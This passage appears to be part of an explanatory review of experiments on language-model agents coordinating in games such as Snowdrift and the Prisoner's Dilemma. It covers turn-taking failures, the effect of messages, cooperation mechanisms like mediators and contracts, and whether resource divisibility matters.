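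GPT-4 dates from 2023, and following a partner that already alternates is easier than establishing turns with one that is equally undecided. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) paired copies of four newer but much smaller models (Gemma 2, Granite 3.3, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5), each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One of their games, Snowdrift, is a form of chicken. Each player gets 3 if both hold back and 0 if both grab. If only one grabs, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1.

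With two of the models, both players switched actions every round in most games, but they usually switched together instead of taking turns. Both Qwen players switched every round in 583 of 600 games, and both Granite players did so in 526 of 599. In 88 per cent of those Qwen games and 80 per cent of the Granite ones, the players held back together in one round and grabbed together in the next. They averaged 1.5 points each, whereas taking turns would have earned them 3 each.

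Two copies of a model with the same instructions and a symmetric history have no obvious way to decide which should go first, and they also tend to produce similar reasoning.

Lorè and colleagues then let the players exchange a one-sentence message before each choice. Averaged over all four models and four games, the rate of switching fell from 64 to 19 per cent, and payoffs rose. Players mostly settled on holding back together, which gives the same payoff as taking turns in Snowdrift but would leave the berth empty at the mooring. The experiment therefore doesn't show that exchanging messages leads agents to take turns.

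More capable models have played a wider range of games. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 38 games. Their coordination scores were fairly similar, between 0.62 and 0.85, but each score combines several games, so a model could do well without being able to take turns. It is not yet known whether the strongest models of late 2026 can establish turn-taking over an indivisible prize.

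### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Some designers try to change the game instead of the agents. *CoopEval* compares four mechanisms for doing this with six language models. Without a mechanism, all six models defected every time they played a single round of a social dilemma.

- Under repetition, the same players meet again and remember what the others did.
- Under reputation, players meet new partners each round and can see their records.
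- Under mediation, a player can hand its decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows in advance.
- Under a contract, players agree on conditional payments, as Christoffersen and colleagues' trained agents did.

In theory, each of these mechanisms can support any outcome that is better for everyone than an equilibrium of the original game. In practice, contracts and mediation worked best among capable models. Repetition did much worse when models met a variety of partners.

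A Prisoner's Dilemma shows why a mediator might be easier to use than repetition. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The mediator promises to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for anyone who delegates alone. Delegating is then at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other player does. If the game is repeated instead, a player has to judge whether its partner will reward cooperation later, which is harder with an unfamiliar model.

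The mechanisms also changed how competition between models affected cooperation. When *CoopEval* simulated populations with these mechanisms, cooperation became more common as the populations shifted towards the models that earned more. In the large groups that Willis and colleagues studied, which had no such mechanisms, copying successful users made cooperation collapse.

None of the four dilemmas in *CoopEval* involves a prize that only one player can have. A mediator could also be useful in contests over such a prize. If two boats competing for one mooring both delegated to a mediator, it could assign the mooring to one tonight and the other tomorrow, so they wouldn't have to work out who goes first.

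### Whether divisibility still matters

The evidence is too weak to conclude that language models can share but can't take turns. Divisible stocks collapsed in groups of GPT-4o agents that could talk, and in groups of newer models that couldn't. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents tended to cooperate in a game about allocating network resources and in another about how much to produce, but that such results depend on the prompt and the model.

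Silent agents preserved the energy reserve when it refilled quickly, but in that case there was enough for everyone. The four agents in Mori and Johnson's main comparison always had two units between them. Scarcity could therefore explain the difference even if divisibility had no effect.

Communication and memory don't explain it well either. Mori and Johnson describe an earlier experiment by Takata and colleagues in which 20 language-model agents could talk about visiting a crowded bar, and attendance still hovered slightly above capacity. The agents requesting whole units also had a record of recent rounds, whereas the households saw only the current state of the reserve and their own supplies.

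The choice of model may matter more than any of this. In the games that Affonso used to measure cooperation, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 per cent. Among Google's Flash models, the rate rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 per cent for Gemini 3. If a fishery is tested with one model and a request game with another, any difference in cooperation could easily come from the models rather than the games.

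Divisibility seems to affect how identical agents fail. If four copies of a model each take a quarter of the sustainable catch, the plan works. If they all request a whole unit, they overload the system, and if they all wait, the units go to waste. The Snowdrift games are the clearest evidence that this happens. Mori and Johnson suspected the same cause in their experiment, but in groups whose agents shared a personality, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated. Those agents may simply have requested units too often.

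An experimenter could test this by offering two units per round to four copies of one model. In one version, agents could request half a unit, and in the other only a whole one, with the same messages and history in both. If the problem is that the agents are identical, giving each one a number from one to four should help much more when they can request only whole units.
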